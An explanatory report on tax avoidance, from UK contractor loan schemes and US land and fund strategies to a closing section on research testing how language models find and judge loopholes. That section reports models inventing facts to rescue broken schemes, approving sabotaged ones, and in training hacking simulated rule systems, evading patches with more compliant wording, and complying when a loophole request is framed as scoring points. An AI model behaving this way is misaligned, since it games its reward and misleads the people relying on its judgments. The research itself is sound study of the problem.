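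The schemes spread through people contractors trusted. Some recruitment agencies steered workers towards particular umbrella companies, promoters paid accountants to refer clients, and users earned fees for recruiting colleagues. Sales material described schemes as approved by a senior barrister, though few buyers saw the barrister's opinion. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the UK tax agency, issues a reference number when someone discloses an avoidance scheme, and promoters cited this number as though it were a mark of approval.

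Finding the loophole cost these promoters almost nothing. The idea was public, firms copied one another, and McCann found no high barrier to entry. Yet typical fees remained at 15% to 20% of a contractor's income. One likely reason is that buyers compared take-home pay and could not compare the schemes' legal quality. Many also did not realise how large the fee was. The sales material implied that their taxes were being paid, so they could reasonably believe that part of the deduction was going to HMRC.

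### Where the saving went

In 2017 Parliament enacted the Loan Charge, which treated every such loan still outstanding on 5 April 2019 as income of a single tax year. It originally covered loans made since 1999, but after an earlier review the government limited it to those made since late 2010.

HMRC estimates that the loan charge applies to about 45,000 people. By the time of McCann's report, about 12,000 had resolved their cases, while 32,000 had not and owed a total of roughly £1.7 billion. The median debt was £21,000. Those with a debt had a median current income of about £50,000, well above the national median of £28,400 but far below the income of a BLIPS buyer. Former HMRC staff told McCann that their colleagues had considered these people "closer to tax credit debtors than tax avoiders", meaning they were more like people repaying overpaid benefits.

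The 1% of users with the biggest debts owed 19% of the total, nearly as much as the 73% who owed less than £50,000 each.

McCann's report includes five illustrative users. The table adds a fee of 18% and the reduced bills under the government's November 2025 settlement terms. The 18% is the lower of the two figures McCann uses to work out a fair settlement. Amounts are rounded.

| Yearly income and time in scheme | Tax avoided | Fees at 18% | Left for the user | Loan Charge bill with interest | Bill on the new terms |
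|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £25,000, 2 years | £7,800 | £9,000 | −£1,200 | £6,800 | £0 |
| £30,000, 3 years | £16,300 | £16,200 | £100 | £21,400 | £2,300 |
| £38,000, 4 years | £32,100 | £27,400 | £4,800 | £54,200 | £11,900 |
| £100,000, 3 years | £100,900 | £54,000 | £46,900 | £150,000 | £80,000 |
| £200,000, 3 years | £247,900 | £108,000 | £139,900 | £316,400 | £246,400 |

The user on £30,000 had gained almost nothing even before HMRC sent a bill, because the promoter's fee matched the tax saved. This agrees with McCann's finding that the schemes offered no significant advantage below an income of about £50,000. At an income of £200,000, the fee was 44% of the saving. Buyers of BLIPS, who were far richer, had paid between 16% and 35%.

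On the new terms, all five users lose money compared with paying the tax normally, by between £1,200 and about £106,000. For the smallest users, the result depends heavily on the fee. At 15%, the user on £30,000 would finish about £500 ahead, while at 18% the same user loses £2,200. The promoter gets by far the largest share at either fee. At 18%, it keeps £16,200, and the Treasury recovers only £2,300 of the £16,300 it lost.

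McCann heard that one promoter had collected more than £100 million in fees and another more than £300 million, though he calls these reports anecdotal. Few promoters have faced serious consequences, and many have disappeared or become insolvent. Some returned to the same customers after 2016 with schemes that supposedly cancelled the Loan Charge, often charging 5% of the outstanding loan.

### Who should pay the tax?

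The tax authority's argument begins with a 2017 Supreme Court ruling that money Rangers, a Scottish football club, had paid into a trust for its players and staff was taxable earnings. HM Treasury's *Government response to the Loan Charge Review 2025* (2025) rests on the principle that people are responsible for their own tax affairs, whatever a scheme's sellers promised. Letting users off would also be unfair to the great majority of taxpayers, who never used a scheme. In the largest cases, individuals avoided more than £5 million in tax. McCann himself told the trade magazine Computer Weekly that repeal would be a mistake, because many people had taken millions out of these schemes and paid little or no tax.

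The government had also warned in 2004 that it might legislate retrospectively against schemes for disguising pay, and in 2010 it announced rules aimed directly at loans from trusts. HM Treasury adds that taxpayers' appeals caused some of the later delay.

The contractors reply that professionals mis-sold them a product and that they were then left to pay for it alone. After taking advice from independent lawyers, McCann concluded that there was an initial case for mis-selling in the broad sense, whether or not a court would award compensation. Contractors also object that the charge overrode the time limits that protect other taxpayers. Someone who avoided the same tax in 2011 by another method could be safe by 2019, while a loan user was not. Taxing several years' loans together also pushed people into higher tax bands. For the user on £38,000 in the table, this raised the tax from £32,100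 to £43,200 before interest.

HMRC's record strengthens their argument. It had thousands of contractor cases open but took hardly any to a tribunal, so promoters could truthfully claim that nobody had successfully challenged their schemes. Some enquiries lasted more than 15 years. By then contractors had spent the money on living costs, and few had savings to meet the bill. McCann reports that ten people took their own lives, wholly or partly because of the stress the charge caused.

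Companies that had used the earlier trusts were in a much better position. The well-advised ones had told their trustees to hold back money in case HMRC won. Between 2011 and 2015 HMRC offered employers a settlement that forgave part of the tax in some cases, and McCann calls the terms very generous. The Loan Charge and Taxpayer Fairness APPG, a cross-party group of MPs, campaigns for the contractors. Its *Annual Report 2024 to 2025* (2025) refers to a "15% deal" between HMRC and large companies, a claim the government says it does not recognise.

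McCann held that the tax was due and that nearly all users bore some responsibility, but that the charge went too far and the settlement terms ignored people's ability to pay. He recommended working out the tax year by year, waiving interest and deducting an amount equal to roughly half the promoter's fee. The government accepted this in November 2025, took a further £5,000 off every bill and capped the total reduction at £70,000. It also barred promoters who had used their own schemes from the new terms.

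The settlement scheme took effect on 5 August 2026. HMRC expects about a third of those eligible to pay nothing, while anyone who does not settle will owe the full charge. The allowance for fees in effect makes other taxpayers cover half of what the promoters took, since nobody expects to recover the money from the promoters.

The new terms also penalise people who cooperated early. In Computer Weekly's *MPs and contractors urge UK government to U-turn*, a contractor who settled in late 2020 and paid a six-figure sum over five years complains that doing nothing would have been cheaper. LITRG (2026), a group that speaks for taxpayers on low incomes, asked the government to include those who had already settled. A minister ruled that out in a statement in Parallel Parliament's *Independent Review of the Loan Charge*. The minister also announced that from April 2026 recruitment agencies would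 be legally responsible for the payroll tax of workers they place through umbrella companies. That moves the legal risk from the worker to a business that can check how the umbrella company pays people.

### Land deals that returned more than they cost

A conservation easement is a permanent promise not to develop a piece of land. An American landowner who gives one to a charity can deduct the value the land loses. Freeman Law's *Senate Releases Report on Syndicated Conservation Easements* describes the "syndicated" version, in which a promoter sets up a partnership, sells shares in it and supplies an appraisal that values the easement at many times what the investors paid.

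The Senate Finance Committee investigated syndicated conservation easements and published its report in August 2020. It focused on deals that gave investors more than $4 of deductions for every dollar they put in, according to Steptoe's *Senate Finance Committee Releases Report on Syndicated Conservation Easements*. *Senate Probe Boosts Effort to Rein in Land Tax Shelters* reports that the committee compared the deals to a vending machine that takes one dollar and gives back two, and found that they would keep costing the government billions unless Congress acted.

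Suppose an investor in the 37% tax bracket pays $50,000 for a share and receives a $200,000 deduction. The deduction saves $74,000 in tax, leaving the investor $24,000 ahead. The price of the share equals about two-thirds of the tax saving, although some of that money pays for the land and the appraisal as well as the promoter. If the IRS later disallows the whole deduction, the investor must repay the $74,000 and may owe a 40% penalty of $29,600 for grossly overstating the value. With the penalty and the $50,000 paid for the share, the total loss would be $79,600 before interest.

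On these figures, the investment pays on average only if the chance of losing the deduction is below about 23%. The chance of an audit was much higher. At the end of 2016, the IRS classified deals with deductions above two and a half times the investment as listed transactions, and both participants and their advisers had to file disclosure statements, according to the IRS (2020). By 2020 it was auditing, or planning to audit, more than 80% of the partnerships it had identified, according to *IRS Audits Conservation Easements* (2021), a blog's summary of the Senate report. Audited investors do not always lose the whole deduction, but those who relied on avoiding an audit had badly misjudged the odds.

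Unlike the British contractors, these investors were not ordinary taxpayers, since only someone with a high income can make full use of a $200,000 deduction. But they did not need the $20 million gain of a typical BLIPS client, because a partnership can divide one large deduction among many people. In 2022 Congress generally barred partnerships from claiming deductions of more than two and a half times what the partners had invested.

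### A tax break whose users kept the gain

Individual retirement accounts spread during the same years as the doctors' partnerships, but with a different result. A 1981 law let every American worker put up to $2,000 a year into one, deduct it from taxable income and pay tax only when they withdrew the money. Tax returns claiming the deduction rose from about 3 million for 1981 to about 16 million for 1985.

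A doctor in the 50% bracket who paid in the full $2,000 saved $1,000 in tax that year, while a clerk in the 20% bracket saved $400. Higher earners therefore gained more, and people who couldn't afford to save gained nothing. Part of the tax was only postponed. But savers kept most of the benefit, because they could open an account at almost any bank for a small charge and didn't have to worry that a court would reject the deduction.

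In 1986 Congress restricted this tax break too, by withdrawing the deduction from many better-paid workers with workplace pensions. The change applied to new contributions, so savers kept the deductions they had already taken and could stop paying in. Partnership investors, however, had paid in advance for deductions they could no longer use.

The British loan promoters had plenty of competitors too, so competition alone does not explain why the savers did better. Savers could assume that the tax deduction worked at any bank and choose the cheapest, whereas contractors could not tell whether any of the loan schemes worked and had to rely on assurances from people who earned a fee for signing them up.

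## When software automated tax-loss trading, who gained?

Before people used chatbots to look for loopholes, investment firms wrote software to automate tax-loss harvesting, a lawful kind of tax avoidance. The software sells investments that have fallen in value so their owner can deduct the loss, and buys similar ones so the owner stays in the market. Cheap online accounts now offer this to small savers, while hedge funds sell much more powerful versions to the rich.

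People, not AI, spotted the tax rules behind these products and designed the trading strategies. Computers made it cheap to apply those strategies every day to thousands of accounts. The products are the nearest precedent for automated avoidance because the technique became available to almost everyone.

### How tax-loss harvesting works

American investors generally pay tax on a gain, or claim a loss, only when they sell. Losses first cancel out the year's capital gains, without limit. Investors can then deduct up to $3,000 a year of any remaining loss from salary and other ordinary income, and carry the rest forward to later years. Chicago Partners, an investment adviser, stresses the $3,000 limit in its own marketing, *Tax-Aware Investment Strategies*.

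Suppose a teacher uses an automated account:

1. In March she puts $20,000 into a fund that tracks large American companies.
2. By September the fund is worth $17,000. The software sells it, which gives her a $3,000 loss.
3. The same day, the software puts the $17,000 into a fund that follows a different index of large American companies. If the market recovers, so do her savings.
4. She has no capital gains that year, so she deducts the $3,000 from her salary. At a tax rate of 22%, she saves $660.
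5. Years later the second fund reaches $20,000 and she sells it. She has made no money overall, but for tax purposes she bought at $17,000, so she owes 15% of a $3,000 gain, or $450.

She finishes $210 ahead and has the use of $660 in the meantime. At 6% a year for ten years, that money would earn about $520 before tax. Much of the benefit of harvesting is therefore an interest-free loan from the government. If she leaves the fund to her children instead of selling it, no one owes the $450 in tax, because American law generally resets the purchase price of an inherited asset to its value at the owner's death.

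The third step has to avoid the wash-sale rule, which stops people from claiming a deduction by selling a share and buying it straight back. Winthrop & Weinstine's *Tax Court Applies Anti-Abuse Rule to Basket Swap Transaction* explains that the rule generally disallows a loss if the investor acquires "substantially identical" shares or securities within 30 days before or after the sale. The meaning of that phrase is not always clear. Lawyers at Pillsbury (2026) list swapping one index fund for another among the routine questions about it, and they treat currencies and cryptocurrency as outside the rule. Harvesting software looks for a replacement that will behave almost like the old investment without being legally the same.

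A careful person could do all this by hand, but software can check prices every day and track the 61-day windows for very little extra cost. That is why even small investors can get automatic harvesting from a robo-adviser, an online service that manages portfolios by algorithm, according to Chief Investment Officer's *The Popularity of Tax Alpha is Growing Among High-Net-Worth Investors*. At 0.25% a year, a common fee for such accounts, the teacher pays $50 on her $20,000, which also covers managing her money. Like the retirement savers of the 1980s, she can choose a provider largely on price, because the IRS accepts the technique whichever provider she uses.

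But the $3,000 limit also caps her saving at $660 a year unless she has capital gains, no matter how good the software is.

### Owning the index share by share

An investor who holds a single index fund has a loss only when the whole fund is worth less than it cost. With direct indexing, the investor instead owns shares in hundreds of the index's companies, so software can sell the ones that have fallen, even in a year when the index rises.

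Say someone puts $200,000 directly into the 500 companies in an index, and the index rises 8%. An investor in an ordinary index fund has no loss to claim. But if some of the direct holder's shares cost $50,000 and have fallen by a fifth, the holder can sell them, claim a $10,000 loss and move the money into similar companies. Doing this by hand for 500 companies would cost far more than it saved. The method still suits larger accounts, because the money has to be spread across hundreds of companies, although brokers who sell fractions of a share have made smaller accounts workable.

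The extra losses are worth most to people who have gains to offset. An investor with a $10,000 loss and no gains deducts $3,000 and carries $7,000 forward, while someone with the same loss who has just sold other shares at a $10,000 profit can use all of it at once.

The tax benefit of direct indexing also shrinks as an account ages. Share prices tend to rise over the years, and each harvest replaces a share with one bought at a lower price. Eventually nearly everything in the account is worth more than it cost, so few losses are left to take.

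### Borrowing to produce more losses

Leveraged long-short funds and accounts solve that problem for people who can borrow. If a client has $1 million of shares, for example, the manager uses them as collateral to borrow and buy another $1 million of shares that look promising, and to sell short $1 million of shares that look weak. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later, so the seller loses money if the price rises.

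If every share then rises by 10%, the client's $2 million of holdings gain $200,000 and the short positions lose $100,000. The client is $100,000 better off before interest and fees, the same as with an ordinary $1 million portfolio. The manager closes the losing short positions and keeps the shares that have gained, so the client's tax return shows a loss of $100,000. If the market falls instead, the short positions gain and the manager sells the holdings to harvest their losses.

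A client who has just sold a company can set that $100,000 loss against the gain. This saves $23,800 in tax that year at the top rate on long-term gains, which is 23.8% including a surtax on investment income. A client with no gains could deduct only $3,000 that year, saving $1,110 at the top rate on salaries.

Investors put more than $150 billion into tax-aware long-short strategies in three years, according to industry estimates cited in Hedgeweek's *IRS signals potential crackdown on AQR-linked tax-aware trading strategy*. One of the largest managers of these strategies is AQR Capital Management, a hedge fund firm that trades largely by computer model. AQR's assets grew by $75 billion in 2025 to $189 billion, and the trade publication *Chief Investment Officer* attributes part of that growth to its tax-aware funds.

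As with BLIPS, the client needs a lender. *IRS targets 351 ETF conversions in new guidance on tax strategies* (Almazora, 2026) reports that custodians, the brokers that hold clients' investments, have been tightening access to such accounts. The lending is much less unusual than a fifty-to-one bank loan, but it is still unavailable to the teacher.

### How Delphi Plus produces losses that offset a salary

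The methods described so far produce capital losses, which are of little use to a surgeon or banker whose income is mostly pay. AQR's Delphi Plus produces ordinary losses, which investors can deduct from their salaries without the $3,000 limit. It uses derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something such as a share price or an exchange rate. Tax law treats profits and losses on some derivatives as ordinary and on others as capital, and the holder can sometimes influence which treatment applies.

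In an account that draws on an analysis by the accounting firm EY, *AQR’s $7.6 Billion Delphi Plus Strategy Comes Under Treasury Scrutiny* (2026) lists three techniques that the government has questioned in funds of this kind:

- **Ending swaps selectively.** A swap is a contract to exchange payments linked to, for instance, a group of shares. A scheduled payment generally counts as ordinary income or loss, while ending the contract early generally gives a capital gain or loss. A manager can therefore end the winning swaps early and let the losing ones run to their payment dates.
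- **Choosing the tax treatment late in the day.** Gains and losses on currency contracts are normally ordinary, but the holder can elect capital treatment on the day the contract begins. A manager who makes several contracts in the morning can wait to see which are ahead and make the election only for those.
- **Pairing unlike contracts.** The manager combines a currency contract that gives ordinary results with an offsetting futures contract that gives capital ones. If the first loses and the second gains, the fund has an ordinary loss, a capital gain and almost no change in its wealth.

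Take a fund with two swaps, one $100,000 ahead and the other $100,000 behind. It has made nothing. If the gain counts as long-term capital gain and the loss as ordinary, an investor in the top bracket gets:

tax saved = $100,000 × 37% − $100,000 × 23.8% = $13,200

RSM's *Tax-focused investment strategies face increased Treasury scrutiny* (2026) also puts the advantage at about 13 percentage points. Unlike the teacher's saving, this one leaves no deferred gain, so the investor keeps it permanently if the IRS accepts the treatment.

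Delphi Plus's assets grew from about $6.6 billion in mid-2026 to $7.6 billion by late November. They more than doubled in the first nine months of the year, according to Hedgeweek's *AQR’s tax-efficient hedge fund strategy faces US Treasury scrutiny*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg. AQR introduced a new share class with a performance fee of 25% of profits, up from a previous maximum of 20%. JPMorgan Asset Management and AllianceBernstein are developing their own tax-efficient products.

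New rivals have not forced the price down so far. The higher fee costs the client an extra $5,000 on a $100,000 investment profit. If the fund also delivered the $13,200 tax saving above, that increase alone would take more than a third of it. The comparison is rough because AQR also charges for investment returns, and clients may think its trading is worth the money. But AQR can evidently charge more even while the product is under official suspicion, which suggests that buyers care a great deal about the after-tax result and have few substitutes.

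### Swapping a portfolio without selling it

Anyone who has held shares for decades, or harvested losses for years, ends up with investments worth far more than their cost for tax purposes. Selling them to buy something else would trigger a large tax bill. Since 2021, some wealthy investors have avoided that bill by using their shares to start an exchange-traded fund (ETF), a fund that trades on a stock exchange.

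The method joins two provisions that Congress wrote for other purposes. One is section 351 of the tax code, which lets people hand property to a company in return for its shares without paying tax on the property's gain. Swedroe, in *The ETF tax loophole Wall Street is not so quietly exploiting*, traces it to a law that Congress passed more than a century ago to help small business owners incorporate. The other dates from 1986, seven years before the first American ETF. It lets a fund pay departing investors in shares that have risen in value, and the fund owes no tax on the gain. According to K&L Gates' *IRS and Treasury Discuss Current Issues With ETFs and Tax Aware Strategies* (2026), most people think Congress meant to help mutual funds that faced a rush of withdrawals.

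Suppose an investor has $10 million of shares that cost $2 million.

1. The investor gives the shares to a new ETF and receives $10 million of its shares. Under section 351, no tax is due.
2. A large bank or broker, known as an authorised participant, gives the ETF $10 million of different shares, the ones the fund really wants, and also receives ETF shares.
3. Soon afterwards the authorised participant hands its ETF shares back. The ETF pays it with the investor's old shares, and under the 1986 provision the fund owes no tax either.

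The investor now owns a fund of new investments and has paid no tax on an $8 million gain. At a 23.8% rate, the postponed tax is about $1.9 million. It comes due if the investor sells the ETF shares, but is generally eliminated if heirs inherit them.

The original portfolio must already be fairly diversified. Usually, no single company can make up more than 25% of it, and the five largest together can make up no more than 50%. *Chief Investment Officer* cites a count of 116 ETFs started this way, with about $21 billion in assets.

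### The same tools in different hands

The table compares the worked examples. All the amounts are illustrative, and they leave out fees and interest.

| Method | Money invested | Loss or gain involved | Tax saved in the year | Tax due later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated account | $20,000 | $3,000 loss against salary | $660 | $450 on selling |
| Direct indexing | $200,000 | $10,000 loss against gains at 15% | $1,500 | About the same on selling |
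| Leveraged long-short | $1 million | $100,000 loss against gains at 23.8% | $23,800 | About the same on selling |
| Ordinary-loss fund | Varies | $100,000 ordinary loss and equal capital gain | $13,200 | None, if the IRS accepts it |
| ETF seeding | $10 million | $8 million gain postponed | $1.9 million | About the same on selling |

In the year the market falls, the teacher does well for the size of her account, saving 3.3% of what she invested. In most years she saves much less, and the limit stops her benefit from growing with her savings. The wealthier investors can use larger losses because they have gains to offset, and a long-short manager can produce losses in almost any market.

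Tax rates widen the gap even when two people buy the same product. Anyone with a brokerage account can buy a box-spread ETF, which combines options so that the holder earns roughly the return on a Treasury bill but reports a capital gain instead of interest. If the ETF returns 4% a year, a saver with $20,000 earns $800 and saves $56 in tax by paying 15% instead of 22%. An investor with $20 million earns $800,000 and pays 23.8% instead of 40.8%, the top rate on interest including the surtax. That saves $136,000, about 2,400 times the smaller saver's benefit on 1,000 times the money.

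The faster-growing products also have higher minimum investments, according to Chief Investment Officer, and American securities law generally reserves hedge funds for people with high incomes or substantial wealth. Computers cut the labour in every version of the technique, but the teacher still had no large capital gain, 37% tax rate or broker willing to lend her a million dollars.

### The Treasury objects

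On 21 July 2026, officials from the Treasury and the IRS told a meeting of the Wall Street Tax Association that some of these results looked "too good to be true". K&L Gates reports that they named ETF seeding, box spreads and the derivative trades behind ordinary losses, and asked the industry for more information. They also said they did not object to many traditional strategies or to the ordinary working of ETFs. One official, Salinger, said the Treasury was not prepared to "turn the blind eye to aggressive planning", according to the law firm Seward & Kissel. The next day the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, wrote on X that tax rules should reward investment, "not abusive financial engineering".

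Two documents followed on 28 September. The narrower one, Revenue Ruling 2026-20, addresses the three-step ETF swap. The IRS relies on the substance-over-form and step-transaction doctrines to treat the fund as a conduit. On that view, the investor exchanged the old shares for the authorised participant's new ones and then put the new ones into the fund, so the whole gain is taxable at once.

In *Treasury Follows Through on "Too Good to Be True" ETF Tax Strategies*, Speck (2026) thinks the policy is clear but its legal support is thin. The IRS relied on well-known cases without working through the later ones, whose outcomes depended heavily on the details. Planners may therefore change the timing or avoid formal commitments. A fund could also replace the contributed shares gradually, as in the version that Mondaq describes. Speck adds that two of the three parties have real commercial reasons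 for their actions. The authorised participant makes a market in the fund's shares, and the fund needs to get rid of investments that do not suit it. A court might give those reasons more weight in a less carefully arranged deal.

The IRS also expressed no view on investors who contribute shares that fit the new fund's strategy and that the fund expects to keep. An investor whose portfolio already resembles an index can still use section 351 without being covered by the ruling.

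Notice 2026-62 is broader, but it does not change any rule or classify anything as a listed transaction. In it, the two agencies describe the derivative trades, box spreads and several other fund strategies as possibly abusive, including a version of ETF seeding that uses a partnership to help people whose shares are too concentrated to qualify alone. They say they may change rules or list transactions later, that new guidance could apply retroactively, and that the IRS could challenge abusive deals under existing law in the meantime. They also promise to target specific abuses and to respect the market's expectations about conventional planning.

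The comment period closed on 28 October. *AQR's $7.6 Billion Delphi Plus Strategy Comes Under Treasury Scrutiny* reports that by late November fund managers and their clients were still waiting to learn whether the final guidance would cover only the most contrived trades. Much of the industry may fall outside the guidance. Hedgeweek reports that the IRS accepts that broad strategies based on shares can be consistent with established tax management. Most of AQR's roughly $70 billion tax-aware business consists of long-short strategies that harvest capital losses. Industry lawyers warn that a new tax treatment for derivatives could also disrupt ordinary users of swaps.

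### Do the investment returns come first?

AQR says it designs its strategies primarily to earn investment returns and builds tax efficiency into how it carries them out. It has also said it adapts them to new rules. Its co-founder, Cliff Asness, answered Bessent by posting "Perhaps start at the top?" with a link to a speech in which President Trump talked about minimising his own taxes.

The firm's defence has some merit. A related AQR fund, the Delphi Long-Short Equity Strategy, returned 24.4% in 2024 and another 12.1% in the first four months of 2025, when the American market was falling, according to Hedgeweek's *AQR’s Delphi long-short strategy up 3.2% in April*. A BLIPS partnership could never have attracted a client on its returns. Delphi Plus is a different product, but a firm with that record can plausibly say that people would invest with it even without the tax benefits.

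The returns do not explain the particular trades that the government has questioned. Electing capital treatment for only the winning currency contracts does not change what the contracts earn before tax. A court might well find a real business if it judged the fund as a whole, but it would have more trouble finding a non-tax purpose if it examined each election or swap termination separately.

Investors in these funds also face a different risk from KPMG's clients, who hoped the IRS would never notice. AQR sells its funds openly and the government already knows how they work, so the main danger is a later rule or court case. RSM warns that the tax benefits may not last as long as the investment and that some of these products are hard to exit. If the Treasury acts retroactively, the investors will owe the tax. AQR would presumably keep the performance fees it already collected, since it charges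 them on investment profits.

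## How good is AI at finding loopholes?

People found the rules that tax-loss software applies, but large language models can now try to find such rules themselves. In *Posting Through the Singularity*, the legal scholar Scott Shapiro (2026) argues that a machine can find a loophole before any lawyer does if it takes the rules more seriously than the people who wrote them did.

Profiting from tax loopholes with AI requires a model to propose schemes and someone to tell which ones work and which ones a court would accept. Models are much better at proposing schemes than at checking them, and researchers have hardly tested whether models can predict how a court would rule. The most direct tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, which are now several generations old.

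### A test set of 36 known schemes

Blair-Stanek and colleagues built a set of test cases called Shelter Check, named after their 2022 proposal that governments use AI to search for loopholes first. It contains 36 American schemes, which a tax lawyer worked out in detail from public sources. The IRS's register of listed transactions supplied 29 of them, four came from court cases, two from drafting flaws in the 2017 tax law and one from an IRS news release. The researchers left out schemes that rely on inflated valuations, such as the conservation easement deals, because those do not depend on the wording of the law.

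For each scheme, the set records the relevant passages of law, the taxpayer's starting facts, the goals, the steps and a numbered legal argument that the steps achieve the goals. Each entry also includes one step deliberately altered to make the scheme fail.

In the first scheme, a foreigner owns an asset that cost $100 and is now worth $20. The foreigner puts it into a trust, and after some further steps an American taxpayer gets the sole power to take the property out of a second trust. The American then claims the $80 loss. In the sabotaged version the foreigner holds that power instead, so the American has no loss to claim.

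### Can a model invent a scheme that works?

In the easier of the two creative tests, the models had to fill in a missing step in a tax scheme. The researchers removed one step at a time, 144 in all, and graded each answer from 0 to 3. The best models earned a 3 on slightly over half. The schemes were almost certainly in the models' training data, but public sources leave out the details, so the models could not simply recite the answers.

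In the harder test, two 2024 models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had to write a whole scheme. For each of the 36 cases, the researchers gave them the law, the facts and the goals, but none of the steps, and each model made one attempt. A tax expert gave a score of 3 only to schemes that worked under the supplied law, met the goals and respected basic commercial reality, whether or not they resembled the original.

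| Model | Schemes that worked | Average grade |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 11 of 36 (31%) | 1.47 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 of 36 (19%) | 1.23 |

The researchers called the models' abilities "generally mediocre but with occasional flashes of brilliance". A success rate of nearly a third is still high when each attempt costs so little, because a user can discard the failures and try again.

But the test left out a large part of the search, because an expert had already picked out the relevant passages of tax law and chosen goals that some scheme could achieve. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) used GPT-4o, an older model, to look for a known inconsistency in the tax code, and only one of three ways of prompting it succeeded. The model struggled to find the problem without guidance from an expert.

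### The common trust fund scheme

Blair-Stanek and colleagues found no match for one of o1-preview's 11 successes in court decisions, IRS documents or elsewhere. Its prompt came from a known scheme involving common trust funds and straddles. A common trust fund is a pool in which a bank invests money for the trusts it looks after. A straddle is a pair of opposite bets, so when one loses $1 million, the other gains $1 million.

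Suppose the taxpayer owns 80% of a $10 million fund and other investors own the rest.

1. The fund enters a straddle. One side falls by $1 million and the other rises by $1 million, so the fund as a whole has made nothing.
2. The fund closes the losing side. The taxpayer's share of the loss is $800,000.
3. The other investors add $30 million. The fund is now worth $40 million, and the taxpayer owns only 20% of it.
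4. Later in the same tax year, in a new accounting period, the fund closes the winning side. The taxpayer's share of the gain is $200,000.

The taxpayer reports a net loss of $600,000 without losing any money. Deducting that loss from other gains taxed at 23.8% saves $142,800. Congress has restricted the use of straddles to create tax losses, but the scheme avoids those restrictions because the taxpayer closes both sides in the same tax year.

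The other investors report a net gain of $600,000 that they never made. They would presumably have to be organizations that pay no tax, or the taxpayer would have to compensate them.

The expert gave this scheme the top grade, but the same researchers later wrote that it would probably lose in court and is likely a reportable transaction. The grade measured only whether the scheme worked under the passages of law in the prompt, while a judge could also ask what the arrangement was for. The scheme looks vulnerable to the economic substance doctrine because the investment can barely make or lose money, and the people who absorb the taxable gain join halfway through.

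The researchers still called the result a "wake-up call" about the risk to tax revenue. They think the model probably didn't copy a private planning document, because advisers guard those closely. But it started from the law, facts and goals of a scheme the IRS already knew about, so it found a new way to reach a goal that people had chosen.

### Can a model recognise a scheme that fails?

Blair-Stanek and colleagues tested how well newer models, from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, could check schemes. They showed each model the original schemes and the sabotaged ones, without the expert's legal argument, and asked whether the claim that each scheme met its goals was "viable", meaning good enough to avoid penalties. An expert would have rejected every sabotaged scheme.

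| Model | Original schemes judged viable | Sabotaged schemes judged viable |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 35 of 36 | 12 of 36 |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 of 36 | 14 of 36 |
| Anthropic Claude Sonnet 4 | 35 of 36 | 20 of 36 |
| Meta Llama 3.3 70B | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |

The models tended to agree with whatever they read, and some invented facts to rescue a scheme that could not work. When asked whether the schemes were *correct*, a stricter standard, the first three models rejected every sabotaged scheme. That result means little, because the researchers had rewritten the sabotaged steps until those three models rejected them.

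The same models also graded schemes that o1-preview and Claude 3.5 had written. For agreement with the expert's ranking, o3 and Gemini each scored 0.48 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.30, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relationship. Claude Sonnet 4 never gave a scheme a grade of zero, and it graded half of them more generously than the expert.

Suppose a model drafts 36 schemes and 11 of them work, as happened with o1-preview. If o3 screened them with the error rates in the table, it would approve nearly all of the 11 good ones and about 8 of the 25 bad ones. Claude Sonnet 4 would approve about 14 of the bad ones. About 42% of the schemes approved by o3 would be broken, and about 56% of those approved by Claude Sonnet 4. These figures are rough, since the flaws in a model's own drafts may be easier or harder to spot than deliberate sabotage.

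### Finding loopholes by trial and error

The models in those tests had one attempt at each scheme. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) studied models that try repeatedly and learn from their results. The researchers built 72 simulated rule systems, together called SocioHack. Of these, 32 reproduce real regulations in areas such as tax, bankruptcy and drug patents, as they stood before the authorities closed known loopholes. Another 20 contain loopholes the researchers planted, and the last 20 move those loopholes to invented worlds, so that a model cannot rely on what it has read about real institutions.

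Each round of training worked as follows:

1. The model under study, a fairly small one called Qwen3-30B, read the rules and a table of points and wrote six plans for scoring well. Its instructions did not mention loopholes.
2. A second model, Gemini 3 Flash, translated each plan into a list of actions, worked out their consequences from a hidden description of the system and awarded points.
3. The training software adjusted Qwen towards the plans that had scored best, a method called reinforcement learning.
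4. When a plan exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch, meaning a new rule against it, and added the patch to the rules for the next round.

In one system, an airline passenger earns a point for every dollar saved and 50 points for arriving. The model's plan included "hidden city" tickets, where the passenger buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the stopover. It also included taking only hand luggage and not linking frequent-flyer accounts to these bookings, to make the airline less likely to notice.

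After ten rounds, the researchers compared the plans with the fixes that real authorities made. Recall is the share of those fixes whose loophole the model found, and precision is the share of the model's strategies that matched one of them. Three other methods had the same limit of 60 plans but did not train the model.

| Method | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 61.25% | 90.85% |
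| 60 independent attempts | 53.75% | 84.34% |
| Combining and varying the best plans | 53.44% | 78.73% |
| Repeated attempts, with patches added | 42.81% | 79.32% |

Training helped, but an untrained model recovered more than half of the historical loopholes when asked 60 times. In the invented worlds, 60 independent attempts achieved a recall of 61%, compared with 52% for training in the same worlds. Much of the ability therefore seems to come from making many cheap attempts, which anyone with access to a model can do.

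Liu and colleagues label only one system as tax. It is based on multinational companies' profit shifting, and the trained model found 80% of its historical loopholes. With other training settings, the figure ranged from 60% to 100%.

Patching slowed the model but did not stop it. The researchers extended training to 100 rounds in five of the systems. In the airline system, the model found 65 distinct loopholes while the system accumulated 54 patches. Many patches banned the visible trick but left the underlying weakness in place, so later plans used the same mechanism but described it in more compliant language. The patches had some effect, since scores peaked early and then fell in four of the five systems. In the last round, the pass rate was zero everywhere except in the airline system.

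The study has limits that matter for tax. Its outcomes are simulated, and it used a model to judge which strategies matched which historical fixes. Human reviewers agreed with the model's judgments in 93 of 100 sampled cases, but two people working independently agreed with each other in only 83. The matching may also favor vague plans, since the single airline plan counted as a match for nine of the ten historical fixes. And because the real loopholes are on the public record, some of the strategies may repeat training data.

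A match shows that a plan targeted a weakness the authorities later closed, but not that the plan would have survived an audit. The researchers present their results as evidence that the process works. They do not estimate economic damage, and they say experts must verify any loophole a model proposes.

The study also suggests that safety training will not stop anyone from using these methods. Models often refused when told to "hack this system", but almost never when asked to score as many points as possible.

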